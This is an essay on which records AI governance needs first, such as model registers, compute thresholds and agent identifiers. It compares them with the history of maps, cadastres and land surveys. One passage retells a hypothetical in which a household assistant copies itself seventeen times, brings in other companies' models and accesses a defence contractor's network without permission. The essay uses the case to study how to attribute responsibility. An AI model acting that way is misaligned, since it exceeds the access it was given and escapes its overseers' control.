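# Which records AI governance needs first, judged by the history of maps and land surveys

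## What it means to say that records come before rules

AI governance is the use of laws, public agencies, technical standards and companies' internal practices to direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many proposals start with a record, such as a register of the chips that train AI systems, a list of the most powerful models or a database of accidents. The reasoning is that an authority cannot apply a rule to something it cannot find, count or attribute to anyone. States faced the same difficulty with land. To tax fields, a ruler had to know where each one lay, how big it was and who held it, and governments spent centuries producing the maps and surveys that settled these questions.

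### What counts as one model

A rule that developers must report every large AI model cannot be obeyed or enforced until someone has established what counts as one model, how large each model is and whose it is. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains roughly this rule. It requires a company to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks after a model crosses a threshold of training computation, or after it becomes clear that the model will.

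A model in this sense is a large neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph, using a vast number of additions and multiplications. A computer adjusts these operations by trial and error during training, instead of a programmer writing them out, and stores the result as a long list of numbers called the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and can also change it through further training, called fine-tuning.

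The European Commission concedes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that common techniques, such as merging two sets of weights, make it difficult to "clearly delineate a model", so it sets the boundary by convention. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training on a large amount of data, and it remains the same model whatever its original developer does to it afterwards. As the law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original's training computation. The same engineering work can therefore count as a change to an existing model or as the creation of a new one, depending on which company does it.

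Size needs a convention as well. Compute is the computing used to train or run AI, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The duty to notify starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission treats a lower figure, 10²³, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", meaning that it can do many different tasks competently. Compute is attractive as a measure because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one quantity that a developer can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and gives the example of a program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech, which exceeds the lower figure but is not general-purpose. Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), adds that outsiders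 may not know how much compute went into the original model, which makes it hard to calculate a third of that amount, and that some institutions have materially changed a model's abilities with far less than a third.

The Act holds a model's "provider" responsible for it, meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the European market under its own name. People still get confused about the rules. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which looks at how developers refer to the law on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes one owner who mistook an indicative figure in the Commission's non-binding guidelines for a threshold in the Act, and so declared the model exempt from the general-purpose rules. The line between a model and the system around it, such as a chatbot with its search tools and filters, also confuses people. *Defining AI Models and AI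 Systems* (2026) argues that drawing this line vaguely leads regulators to put duties on the wrong company or on nobody, and proposes counting only the trained parameters and their architecture as the model.

### The vocabulary of records

The guidelines, the compute estimate and the provider's notification are all representations. A representation is a map, list, number or record that stands for things in the world so that people who are not present can act on them. For example, an official in the capital can use a tax map to bill a farmer they will never meet. A register is an official list whose entries are required by law or have legal effect, such as a register of cars. An inventory is a list made to find out what exists, such as a forester's count of the trees in a sample plot, and its entries have no legal effect by themselves.

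An identifier is a unique and lasting label that lets different records refer to the same thing. The political scientist James C. Scott gives an everyday example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound. A small road in Connecticut joins the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and four other nearby towns each have their own Durham Road. These local names work well until someone injured in a crash has to tell an ambulance dispatcher where they are. The name on state maps, Route 77, identifies the road without this ambiguity.

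Coverage is the share of existing things that a record contains. If a district has 100 parcels of land and the register lists 80, the register's coverage is 80 percent. Coverage is often impossible to compute, because doing so requires an independent way of knowing about the missing 20.

A record is replicable if two competent observers using the same method would produce the same record. France taxed houses by their doors and windows until 1917, and any two assessors could agree on the count, but they could hardly have agreed on how prosperous the family was. Replicability also has a drawback. Peasants responded to the tax by building houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott reports in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that the effects on rural health lasted for more than a century. Training compute has some of the same advantage as the window count. Two engineers with the same logs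 and method should arrive at similar totals, even if they disagree completely about whether the model is dangerous.

Legibility is Scott's term for how far a state can read a society through standard records. In his account, the premodern state was "partially blind" because it knew very little about its subjects' wealth, harvests or even identities. Legibility is always for an outsider, since everyone in a village already knew who held the meadow by the river and learned nothing from a map of it. States made land legible through the cadastre, a systematic record of land parcels that ties each one to a holder and usually to a tax value.

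A cadastre simplifies the property rights it records. Scott imagines a village, based on practices in Southeast Asia, where the trunk of a fallen tree belongs to the family that planted it, the branches to the neighbours and the twigs to any poor villager who carries them off. A cadastre with one column for the owner can't record these divided rights. Because courts and tax offices act on that column, the cadastre tends to bring about single ownership as well as describe it.

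Scott does not treat legibility as a good in itself. In May 1941, under Nazi occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. Together with lists of names, the map guided the deportations. The occupiers chose that purpose, and the same Dutch records could have been used to bring those people food. But a lack of records does not necessarily protect people either. The economist Brad DeLong's reply, *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), describes the landlord Flavius Apion, whose hired men beat tenants in a late Roman countryside where the emperor Justinian could not see what was happening. Apion also headed Justinian's own bureaucracy, so better records alone would probably not have helped the tenants much.

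### From a thing to a sanction

Scott describes three steps by which officials produce standard facts. They create a common unit, count and classify each instance by that unit, and add up the instances to learn something nobody knew before, such as the distribution of tuberculosis by income and district. These totals are enough for planning. Enforcement requires an authority to find a breach, tie it to a responsible party and impose a consequence, so the authority must be able to trace the total back to one parcel and one person. That takes a chain of six steps.

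| Step | A parcel of land | A large AI model in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Give it a unit | Surveyors fix the boundaries of one parcel | The Commission counts one large pre-training run, with the provider's later changes, as one model |
| Measure it | Area, on a uniform scale | Training compute, in FLOP |
| Label it | A lot number on the map | A name and version, or a registration number |
| Tie it to a responsible party | The owner in the property register | The provider that puts it on the market |
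| Check the entry | An inspector compares the map with the ground | The Commission receives the provider's estimate and a description of the method |
| Apply a sanction | A penalty for unpaid tax | A fine for failing to notify |

A gap at any step weakens every step after it. The Stolypin reform in Russia was meant to turn scattered strips of village land into compact farms, but some peasants registered a consolidated farm and went on ploughing their old strips. The unit, label and owner existed on paper, but the check was missing. The AI column looks weak at the same step, because a provider's estimate is still only the provider's claim, even when it comes with an account of how it was made.

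With AI agents, the chain can break at the first step. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps on someone's behalf, such as booking travel, writing and running software, or managing an online shop. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that accepts an assistant's offer to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in several other companies' models. Three months later, federal agents arrive because one of these AIs used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the original and its copies were one agent or eighteen. Such a swarm is plausible, since the developer of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, advertises that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

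Arbel and colleagues separate two jobs that an identifier might do. "Thin" identity ties each action to the human behind it, so the number of agents matters less. "Thick" identity sorts the agents themselves into durable units with stable goals, so that the law can impose consequences on an agent directly. How much identification a rule needs depends on its purpose. A legislature that only wants to hold people liable could settle for thin identity and leave partly open the harder question of what counts as one agent.

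### The records-first thesis

The argument that AI governance should start with records can be traced fairly precisely to *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), which concludes that the "wise and legitimate governance of AI begins with registration". The paper appeared in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It observes that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose about these models, and that companies could only guess at their rivals' work. Governments therefore could not judge whether warnings of catastrophe were sound or hype. The paper proposes a confidential national register for models slightly beyond GPT-4 and a ban on using unregistered ones. It argues that registration need not bring any other substantive requirement at that point, since existing law already prohibited many of the worst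 uses.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has since generalized this. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026, forthcoming in *PNAS*) distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from legal infrastructure, the institutions and processes that produce those rules and carry them out. Debates about AI have focused on the rules and taken the infrastructure for granted. In short, the idea is that "you can't regulate what you can't see", and it rests on Scott's concept of legibility.

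Hadfield gives three reasons why AI is harder for regulators to observe than earlier technologies. The models are general-purpose, so a regulator cannot watch just one industry. Nobody can explain scientifically why they work or predict what abilities will appear as they grow. And private companies develop the most advanced ones under trade secrecy. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, but outsiders cannot rebuild a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). The proposed registration threshold therefore marks the point where government knowledge runs out and is not meant to show where danger begins.

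Bullock (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, in describing "radical optionality", a strategy developed with Christoph Winter. Because nobody knows what advanced AI will do, governments should avoid heavy restrictions for now and build the capacity to regulate later. The strategy puts reporting requirements, transparency mandates and whistleblower protection first, as "foundational building blocks". This position is looser than Hadfield's because it includes whistleblowing, which can inform a government without adding anything to a register.

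A compulsory register itself requires rules. Legislators have to enact the duty to register, the threshold at which it applies and the penalty for a false entry, and Hadfield's version adds penalties for commercial buyers who fail to verify that a model is registered. "Records before rules" therefore means postponing only the substantive rules about how safe a model must be, which tests it must pass and what it may not do.

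### Three claims that can fail separately

The thesis makes three claims, about necessity, sufficiency and timing. The history of land records provides several centuries of evidence on each, while AI provides only a few years. There is no reason to expect the same verdict on all three.

Necessity is the claim that an authority cannot govern a thing without a record of it. Arbel and colleagues make this claim about agents, arguing that we must be able to identify them before we have "any hope" of governing them. Scott has made both a stronger and a weaker version of the claim. In the Cato Unbound essay, he says that intervening in society for any purpose "requires" some mapping that makes society legible. In *Seeing Like a State*, he treats illegibility only as a hindrance. A state that wants a few tons of grain and some conscripts can get by in ignorance, clumsily and with the help of local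 guides, but a state that wants to change its citizens' daily habits may find the same ignorance disabling. The book's version seems more believable, and it makes the need for records depend on how ambitious the rule is. Even this weaker version would be less convincing if an authority had done something ambitious well without systematic records.

None of these writers claims that a record is enough. Hadfield calls registration a base on which to build further regulation as the need appears. The idea that a record is enough still deserves a test, because a legislature that has set up a register can easily act as though the job were done. Hadfield comes closest to this idea in describing registration as an "off-switch" that stops a model's deployment when its entry is suspended. But deployment stops because buyers face penalties for using an unregistered model. Without that prohibition and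 someone willing to enforce it, suspending the entry would not stop deployment.

The remaining claim, about timing, is that the record has to exist before the substantive rule. This can be false even where records are indispensable, since the record might be created together with the rule or because of it. The EU wrote its duties into law in 2024, and the Commission published its account of what counts as one model on 18 July 2025, fifteen days before those duties began to apply. A more basic difficulty is that people who compile records usually have a use in mind. Nineteenth-century Prussia, as Scott notes, recorded the age and sex of its migrants but not their religion, because officials wanted to find men dodging military service. Officials who set up a register of AI models before deciding what they want to prevent have to guess what information they will need. Hadfield's answer is to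 ask for a broad minimum (size, training data, tests, known capabilities and risks) and let the register's staff learn from what comes in.

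## How maps turned authority over people and towns into authority over territory

For most of European history, rulers claimed authority over people and places rather than over areas of land with lines around them. A medieval king held towns, castles, revenues and the loyalty of particular people. His power was strongest near his towns and castles and weakened towards frontier zones where nobody could say exactly whose land it was. One lord could owe homage to two kings. Jurisdiction is the legal authority of a body over a defined set of people, places or things. It often depended on who a person was, so a priest and his next-door neighbour might answer to different courts.

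Linear borders now divide almost all the world's land among states, and each state claims the same authority everywhere inside its borders. The political scientist Jordan Branch argued, in a 2011 article and the 2014 book *The Cartographic State*, that this arrangement could not have arisen without modern maps. If Branch is right, maps depicted this kind of government more than a century before it existed. That would support putting records before rules, although no ruler had ordered these maps and their makers mostly wanted to sell them.

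### From the coordinate grid to the treaty

Medieval European maps were rare, drawn by hand and not based on a common scale. The world map in Hereford Cathedral, from about 1290, has Jerusalem at its centre. Itinerary maps showed the towns along a route and left out the country between them. Sea charts marked a ruler's claim with a flag drawn at a port.

Medieval governments had plenty of records. Officials wrote down what they needed to know, and French kings kept large archives that listed their rights and privileges in detail. These lists could include a town, a toll and an oath of loyalty side by side, because a list can record things that don't occupy space as easily as things that do.

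Branch's account of the change begins in the fifteenth century, when scholars translated Ptolemy's *Geography*, an ancient Greek work, into Latin. It explained how to place every location on a grid of latitude and longitude. A mapmaker using this grid treats the earth's surface as uniform, so a capital city and an empty moor are both points with coordinates, and neither has to be the centre.

Printing then made these maps common. A few thousand maps were in circulation before 1470, and millions in the sixteenth century. Many buyers were rich people who wanted something beautiful, and publishers could cheaply raise the value of a printed sheet by having it coloured by hand. Colourists needed edges for the areas they filled in, and by the middle of the seventeenth century nearly every map in an atlas had boundary lines, even around Germany and Italy, neither of which had a single government.

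Over several generations, ministers and diplomats who had grown up with atlases came to picture rule as a coloured area inside a line. Feudal bonds and other authority that they never saw on maps began to look like irregularities. Rulers already trying to centralize power, often because wars had become more expensive, found this picture useful because it justified claiming everything inside the line. Treaties and administration changed last, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

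### What negotiators wrote down

The third step is hard to observe because people rarely write down that maps have changed their idea of a kingdom. Branch therefore looks at peace treaties, reasoning that what negotiators exchange shows what they think a ruler can own.

| Settlement | What the parties divided |
|---|---|
| Verdun, 843 | Charlemagne's empire, as a list of jurisdictions, offices and revenues |
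| Cateau-Cambrésis, 1559 | Towns, such as Saint-Quentin, Le Catelet and Ham, which Spain gave back to France with their dependencies |
| Münster, 1648 | Named places, each with its lesser jurisdictions, resources and privileges |
| The Pyrenees, 1659 | Towns in the border region, even though the treaty named the mountains as the natural frontier |
| Vienna and related treaties, 1814–15 | Territories inside lines that the texts describe at length |

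The Münster treaty belongs to the Peace of Westphalia, which textbooks often present as the beginning of the modern system of states. The treaty's negotiators did not refer to a map, and they had to name a right explicitly to transfer it. Goettlich and Branch (2021) note in *Borders and Boundaries* that 65 years later, the Peace of Utrecht of 1713 still allocated authority within Europe by listing places, jurisdictions and objects.

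By 1814 diplomats were using maps, and ordering surveys where they had none. The kings of Prussia and Saxony also renounced any feudal rights they might have held beyond their new frontiers. Such rights had survived two centuries of atlases that did not show them, so rulers still had to abolish them in writing.

Branch's other main evidence is when governments began making their own maps. Sixteenth-century rulers collected maps that publishers were already selling. Around 1600 they started paying mapmakers to combine existing maps. Cardinal Richelieu, the French chief minister, ordered maps of the whole kingdom in the 1620s and 1630s, but Nicolas Sanson compiled much of this work from older sources without taking new measurements. In the late 1660s another minister, Colbert, finally commissioned the astronomer Jean-Dominique Cassini to map France from new surveys. The first complete set of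 these maps appeared in 1744. Commercial atlases had shown France as a single bounded area since the late sixteenth century, roughly a century before the official survey.

Administration took even longer to become territorial. In the 1770s and 1780s France signed more than a dozen treaties that fixed its borders with its neighbours and divided estates that straddled them. In 1790 the revolutionary government replaced the old provinces with départements that it intended to be equal in area.

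This order of events rules out the simplest alternative, that mapmakers drew the boundaries they found. It is weaker evidence that the maps caused the boundaries, because war, taxation, new political theories and the French Revolution could also have contributed during the 150-year delay. Branch also has no direct evidence of what any minister learned from an atlas.

Branch calls mapping necessary to the modern state system but not sufficient. Military competition favoured large, centralized states, which could raise more money and soldiers. But a king could in principle have centralized his control over a collection of towns just as effectively. Branch uses maps to explain why centralization produced bounded areas instead. The claim concerns only the form that states took, and is consistent with the fact that states taxed, fought and made peace without modern maps.

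Comparisons outside Europe are consistent with the claim but do not prove it. The Ottoman Empire, which had close links with Europe, kept its land registers and political claims almost entirely in writing and treated its frontiers as zones made up of places. Chinese mapmakers sometimes used grids to measure distance, but the grids were not part of a global coordinate system. Neither empire developed the European kind of territorial state on its own, but both differed from Europe in so many ways that it is hard to attribute this to maps.

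### The castle at Passavant

In 1608 the French crown sent Claude de Chastillon to survey a complicated stretch of its frontier with Lorraine, which was then a separate duchy. Rulers across Europe were trying to tax more efficiently to pay for their armies, so they had to know who owed them what. Chastillon came back with a written description and maps, so historians can compare the two.

In the text, Chastillon sorted places mainly by feudal allegiance, taxes owed and which court heard the inhabitants' cases. These criteria split the settlement of Passavant, where the château belonged to Lorraine but the town and the wood were French. On the map, he drew a little enclave with the château in the south. Every household in Martinvelle, a village less than a league away, owed tax to the king of France. Chastillon described the village as partly French and partly Lorrain, but his map shows it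 in Lorraine.

The notes could record both facts about Martinvelle, but the map had only one place to put the village. A French tax collector who relied on the map alone would have missed villagers who owed his king money, so the map served the survey's purpose less well than the notes did. The problem was the map's schema, the set of fields that a record contains. It had only one field for the ruler of each spot, so more careful measurement would not have helped. Perhaps a mapmaker could have drawn overlapping authority with symbols or shading, but those of the period did not. A cadastre with one column for the owner cannot record the divided rights to a fallen tree in Scott's village for the same reason.

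A register of AI models could easily repeat the mistake. One company may train a model, another fine-tune it and a third sell it to hospitals. If the form has a single field for the responsible company, whoever fills it in has to choose one, and later readers will not see that responsibility was shared.

### Siam brings in the map from above

In Europe the new maps spread through shops without government direction, but Siam, now Thailand, adopted them by royal decision. Power there had extended outward from a centre into loosely defined borderlands, and local maps reflected this. King Rama IV (reigned 1851–1868) set up Western-style institutions for geography in education and government, though much of the elite resisted. Meanwhile, Britain and France were expanding their colonies nearby and demanded clear borders with his kingdom.

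Within decades, Siamese officials came to treat their country as a uniform territory inside a boundary. They could now negotiate more effectively with the British and French, because their claims took a form that Europeans recognized. They also used the idea to bring their own border regions, which had been largely autonomous, under central control.

Branch takes the case to show what maps can do when they enter a society with a different idea of space. The change was strikingly fast, but Siam is a poor test of whether maps caused it, because two colonial powers were pressing for boundaries at the same time. A government under that pressure had good reason to learn to draw lines, whatever its officials thought about space. The case does show that a government can adopt a foreign form of record to defend itself, and that the people at its margins may suffer as a result.

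### Settlers who surveyed first

*The Colonial Origins of Modern Territoriality* (Goettlich, 2022) directly challenges the cartographic account. It argues that linear borders became a regular system in the English colonies of North America before they did in Europe, and that they grew out of the way settlers measured their farms.

Goettlich defines a linear border strictly. Someone must have described the line precisely enough for a surveyor to trace it (delimitation), and it must at least be possible to mark it on the ground (demarcation). A coloured edge in an atlas does not qualify, because no surveyor could follow it across a field. Modern territoriality, in Goettlich's sense, begins when authorities try to draw such borders as a matter of course, so a single agreed line is not enough. Rome and Carthage agreed on the river Ebro as a limit in 226 BCE, but rivers end at their source and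 cannot separate territories everywhere.

Demand for surveys was unusually high in the colonies. Almost any white man could acquire land, and the hope of owning it outright drew many settlers across the Atlantic. Their claims overlapped, and the resulting lawsuits overwhelmed the courts. In 1621 the Virginia Company appointed William Claiborne as its official surveyor and gave him twenty pounds for instruments and manuals. Three years later the colony's assembly ordered that every planter's land be surveyed and its bounds recorded, and it left small disputes to the surveyor. Plymouth began dividing land among its settlers in 1623. In 1634 Massachusetts told each town to appoint five men to survey its properties. Many landowners taught themselves the basics, and surveying became a common skill, whereas in Europe it was confined to a small profession.

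When two colonies disputed their boundary, the issue was usually which of them could grant a piece of land, so they sent surveyors. The first boundary surveyed this way, between Massachusetts and Plymouth in 1657, followed a property quarrel between the townships of Hingham and Scituate. After Maryland and Virginia ran their line in 1668, Virginians whose land fell on the Maryland side had to pay a fee to have their titles recognized under Maryland law.

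Goettlich examines all 13 boundaries between colonies that were first surveyed up to 1741. In every case, both colonies had an established practice of surveying property before anyone tried to survey the border. In 11 of the 13, Goettlich can identify a property dispute that helped prompt the survey. The surveyors' names are unknown for the 1657 survey, but every other first survey team included someone known for significant property work.

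Maps could hardly have served the same purpose, because the colonists had so few. Only nine maps made in the colonies before 1642 survive, including hand-drawn ones. John Smith's widely circulated maps of Virginia and New England showed no borders. Officials in London began requesting maps from the colonies in the 1670s but seem to have received only one by 1683. The first map published in New England, in 1677, included only boundaries that Massachusetts surveyors had already located on the ground.

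Taxation does not explain the pattern well either. In four of the 13 cases, one colony accepted the other's whole claim, so it could not have expected to gain revenue from the disputed land. Colonial taxes were also low. In 1714, people in Britain paid 5.4 times as much tax per head as people in Massachusetts and 89 times as much as people in South Carolina.

After independence, Americans brought the habit of drawing linear boundaries into diplomacy. European empires had usually left their American frontiers vague. In the century before independence, their treaties defined only one North American boundary, along the Mississippi in 1763. The American Congress opened its peace terms of 1779 with a line that ran for thousands of miles, and Britain accepted most of it in 1783. From then until 1825, treaties between the United States and European empires used linear borders, except for the Louisiana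 Purchase of 1803. Britain, France and Spain repeatedly proposed Native American buffer states instead of a direct border, and the Americans refused. Even the surveyors whom Britain and Spain appointed to mark the new borders were colonists who had held official posts overseeing property surveys.

Goettlich (2025), in *From Frontiers to Borders*, extends the argument to other colonies without claiming that property disputes explain them all. In British India, boundary surveys grew out of a wider effort to gather information, which intensified around 1790 as officials came to distrust their Indian informants. In Malaya in 1875, the colonial official D. D. Daly asked where one principality ended. One answer was that if you washed your head before setting out, it would not be dry by the time you arrived. Another was that the limit lay as far along the river as a gunshot carried from a certain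 hill. People who lived there could presumably work with such limits, but Daly replaced them with baselines, distances and coordinates. Goettlich describes modern territoriality as the history of a technical practice, and explains where it appeared by where the experts were.

### Whether the picture or the practice drives change

Goettlich's evidence seriously weakens any general claim that a culture of maps must come before linear borders, because the 13 colonies built a system of such borders with hardly any maps. It does less to weaken Branch's account of Europe, where printed maps were plentiful, surveyors were few, and lines on the ground came late. Goettlich concedes that some settlers may have seen maps of neatly bordered countries before they sailed, and neither side can establish what they made of them.

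The two accounts are partly about different things. A map is enough to make a claim. In the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, Spain and Portugal divided the lands beyond the Atlantic by a line, long before Europeans had explored most of them. Branch counts this as an early case of territory defined by maps, which is right as far as the claim goes. But the treaty could not settle which of two governments had the right to sell a farmer a particular field. Surveyors had to do that by marking the ground in a way both neighbours would accept. Similarly, atlas readers had known France's outline for generations before officials fixed its frontier.

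For enforcement, then, the practice of surveying seems to matter more than the map. Records still matter, because a property survey produces one too, and Virginia's law of 1624 required an entry for every plot. But people with a dispute to settle made and used the surveyor's record, and they had an immediate reason to object if it was wrong, whereas a map publisher in Amsterdam lost nothing by putting a village in the wrong country.

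The colonial case also complicates the claim about timing. Virginia's legislators already had rules of ownership, and courts full of disputes over them, before they ordered surveys to make those rules workable. The US government later took this practice much further when it divided its western lands into squares for sale.

If AI governance follows this pattern, a regulator will get further by using measurements engineers already make for their own reasons than by inventing categories. The EU's compute threshold uses such a measurement, since developers have to plan and pay for their computing whether or not a law requires them to report it. A public list of powerful models could still matter as an atlas did, by changing what ministers and voters imagine when they talk about governing AI. But that influence would be slow and hard to steer, and the list would not verify anyone's figures.

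### Territory in the law

Lawyers made a version of the cartographic argument before Branch did. Ford (1999), in *Law's Territory (A History of Jurisdiction)*, begins with examples of territorial jurisdictions, including New York City, Switzerland, Vatican City and a Californian utilities district. These are rigidly mapped areas within which official bodies exercise defined powers. Ford argues that this arrangement is a fairly recent invention that depended on modern cartography, though people now find it hard to imagine government organized any other way. Before then, legal authority generally followed a person's status.

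van den Hoven, in *Jurisdiction*, summarizes the features that Ford considers typical. Authority runs by area instead of by family or rank. The boundaries are clear and, outside a crisis, undisputed. Territory is an abstract space defined by latitude and longitude, whatever happens to be in it, and the areas fit together without gaps. Ford calls such a space an "empty vessel" for government power and the whole system the midwife of the administrative state. It is easy to see why. An agency that governs an area can apply one rule to everyone in it, without first establishing whose vassal each person is or which church they belong to.

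Legal thought also shifted slowly. According to Ryngaert's *Territory in the Law of Jurisdiction* (2017), the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius described jurisdiction as authority primarily over persons and only secondarily over a place. As late as 1927, in the *Lotus* case between France and Turkey, an international court held that states had wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad unless a specific rule prohibited it. Ryngaert writes that territory became firmly dominant in legal doctrine in the decades after that, with an influential draft convention from Harvard in 1935. Ryngaert also argues that making territory central was a political choice, but the historical explanation for that choice comes largely from Branch, so Ryngaert's agreement is not independent confirmation.

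Szigeti (2017), in *The illusion of territorial jurisdiction*, argues that jurisdiction was never fully territorial. Since the mid-nineteenth century, states have also relied on effects jurisdiction, which means applying their law to conduct abroad because it has effects at home. Szigeti therefore rejects both parts of the usual history, in which territorial jurisdiction arose in the mid-seventeenth century and broke down in the mid-twentieth, when aircraft and telecommunications made it easy to act across borders.

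Szigeti also argues that lawyers can easily turn a claim to jurisdiction based on effects into a territorial one, because they can choose which part of an event counts as its location. Ryngaert gives an example, though for a different purpose. The European Union applied its emissions trading rules to the entire route of any flight that took off from or landed at a European airport, and the EU's highest court accepted this in 2011 as consistent with the territorial principle. The airport is in Europe, but most of the fuel on a flight from San Francisco burns elsewhere. Szigeti concludes that nobody could draw a map of jurisdiction, and that most conflicts over it are better understood as conflicts between communities and their legal orders.

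Some scholars date the change later. Krisch (2022), in *Jurisdiction Unbound*, finds that the main categories of jurisdiction have loosened in recent decades, above all in the regulation of global business, while lawyers kept talking as though nothing had changed. Szigeti (2025), in *Post-jurisdiction (The erosion of jurisdiction doctrine)*, calls this habit "zombie territoriality" and suggests that international law may have moved beyond a doctrine of jurisdiction. But territory still sets strict limits in refugee and human rights law, while criminal and competition law treat it flexibly.

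Branch's evidence from treaties still holds. Diplomats did stop trading lists of towns and start drawing lines, however their courts handled cases that crossed them. But given Szigeti's objection, a line can settle which state a piece of ground belongs to, while officials will still have to argue over which state has authority over an act that begins on one side and does harm on the other. AI will produce many such acts, since the people who use the models in a data centre may live anywhere.

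### What could not be drawn

Feudal bonds, oaths and rights over particular trades or revenues had all been accepted grounds for authority, and written lists could record them. They weakened as lines became the normal way to describe rule, though some survived for a long time in practice. Lauren Benton's *Anomalies of Empire* describes European empires as patchworks in which some peoples fended off conquest or bargained for partial autonomy, and colonial powers sometimes created semi-independent zones themselves. Imperial maps that showed an empire in a single colour left out these differences.

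Maps made it easier to overrule those who held authority over people and towns. In the Pyrenees, French and Spanish officials delineated the border in the late eighteenth century, over the protests of local elites, and then used it to impose direct rule on communities that had largely run their own affairs. In North America, settlers could treat the land as empty only by disregarding its existing owners. A 1638 treaty between Connecticut, the Mohegans and the Narragansetts had acknowledged the parties' authority without specifying any boundaries. More often, settlers bought Native land one plot at a time and had each plot surveyed. Some Native Americans tried to stop the surveys, and Iroquois diplomats cut short the survey of the Mason–Dixon line, between Pennsylvania and Maryland.

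The change is also visible in who could take part in diplomacy. When France, England and Burgundy negotiated at Arras in 1435, Paris and other towns sent their own representatives. After 1815, European diplomacy recognized only territorial states as political actors.

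## How land surveys made taxes and property enforceable

A border settles which land a government may tax, but officials still have to work out who owes what for each field. They did this with cadastres, which record each plot's size, location and holder. This kind of record is very old. *Surveys and Surveyors of the Public Domain*, Cazier's training book for US government surveyors, describes a Babylonian boundary stone from three or four thousand years ago. Its inscription gives the size of the plot (five gur of cornland, measured by the great cubit), the district and province, and the names of the official surveyor and the owner, Gula-Eresh. These details are followed by long curses on anyone who moves the stone, which presumably helped enforce the boundary as a court would.

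### From a field to a tax bill

Napoleon's government began a cadastre of France in 1807. Surveyors and clerks worked through the country one commune (the smallest unit of local government) at a time and finished around 1850, having recorded more than 100 million parcels.

The surveyors needed a unit and a measure before they could start. The unit was the parcel, a continuous piece of land with one owner and one use, so a meadow and the ploughed field next to it were two parcels even if the same family owned both. The measure was the hectare, 10,000 square metres, which the Revolution had introduced to replace many local measures. Older measures were often based on work. In some places, as Cazier notes, an acre was the part of a field that a farmer could sow with barley in a day. That was useful to the farmer because a day's work covers less ground on heavy clay, but a minister could not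 use it to compare two provinces.

Next, officials agreed on the limits of the commune, and a surveyor covered it with a network of large triangles. Because one side of a triangle and its angles are enough to calculate the other two sides, the surveyor could measure one line on the ground and find most of the others by measuring angles. Gemma Frisius had published this method in 1533. The survey team then measured every parcel within the network.

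The map divided the commune into lettered sections and numbered the parcels in each, so a field might be B 214. Clerks then wrote two lists. The first gave the owner of each parcel, in parcel order, and was used to find out who owned a particular field. The second had a page for each owner with all of that person's parcels on it, which a tax collector needed to work out what the person owed.

Local landowners did much of the valuation. They sorted each kind of land into at most five classes by quality and agreed on how much net income a hectare of each class yielded in a typical year. Each owner received a statement of their parcels and could object to the recorded area or class.

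After that, calculating the tax was simple arithmetic. The government set a national total and divided it among the départements and then among the communes. Suppose a commune has to raise 1,500 francs and its parcels have a combined assessed income of 12,000 francs. Each owner owes an eighth of the assessed income from their own land. Two hectares of second-class meadow, assessed at 30 francs each, have an income of 60 francs, so their owner owes 7.50 francs. The commune owed the same total however its members divided it, so a landowner who got a field put into too low a class shifted part of their tax onto the neighbours, which gave landowners a reason to check each other's entries.

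Keeping the maps up to date was the weak step. Clerks entered sales and inheritances in the lists every year, but nobody redrew the maps when an owner split a field or built a house on it. France began a general renewal of the maps only in 1930. In ancient Egypt, surveyors had to remeasure the fields after the Nile flooded them each year. Most land changes less dramatically, so it is easy to let the records go out of date.

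The French cadastre was kept for taxation, and an entry in it did not prove ownership. People proved ownership through deeds, so a government could have excellent tax records and still leave buyers unsure what they were buying. Securing property requires a description of the land that a buyer, a neighbour and a judge will all interpret the same way.

### A white oak and a numbered square

The early United States used two systems for describing land. One, metes and bounds, came from England with the colonists and relies on a written description that follows the edge of a parcel from one landmark to the next. *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Institutions* (Libecap and Lueck 2009) quotes a description of a tract in Virginia. It begins "at a white oak in the fork of four mile run" and goes almost due west for 338 poles to the line of a Captain Pearson, then along Pearson's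 line for 188 poles to a gum tree by the stream. A pole is 16.5 feet, so the first side is a little over a mile long.

A neighbour who knew the oak could walk this boundary fairly easily. A stranger would have to find the tree, if it was still standing, and then work out where Pearson's land began, probably by finding another tree.

The Land Ordinance of 1785 required surveyors to divide federal land into squares before anyone could buy it. In this rectangular system, surveyors choose an initial point with a precise latitude and longitude and run two lines through it, a north–south principal meridian and an east–west baseline. Neither line depends on the location of any particular farm. From these lines they mark out square townships, six miles on each side. Each township contains 36 sections of one square mile, or 640 acres. Section 1 is in the north-east corner. The numbers run west along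 the top row to 6, then east along the next row to 12, and continue back and forth to 36.

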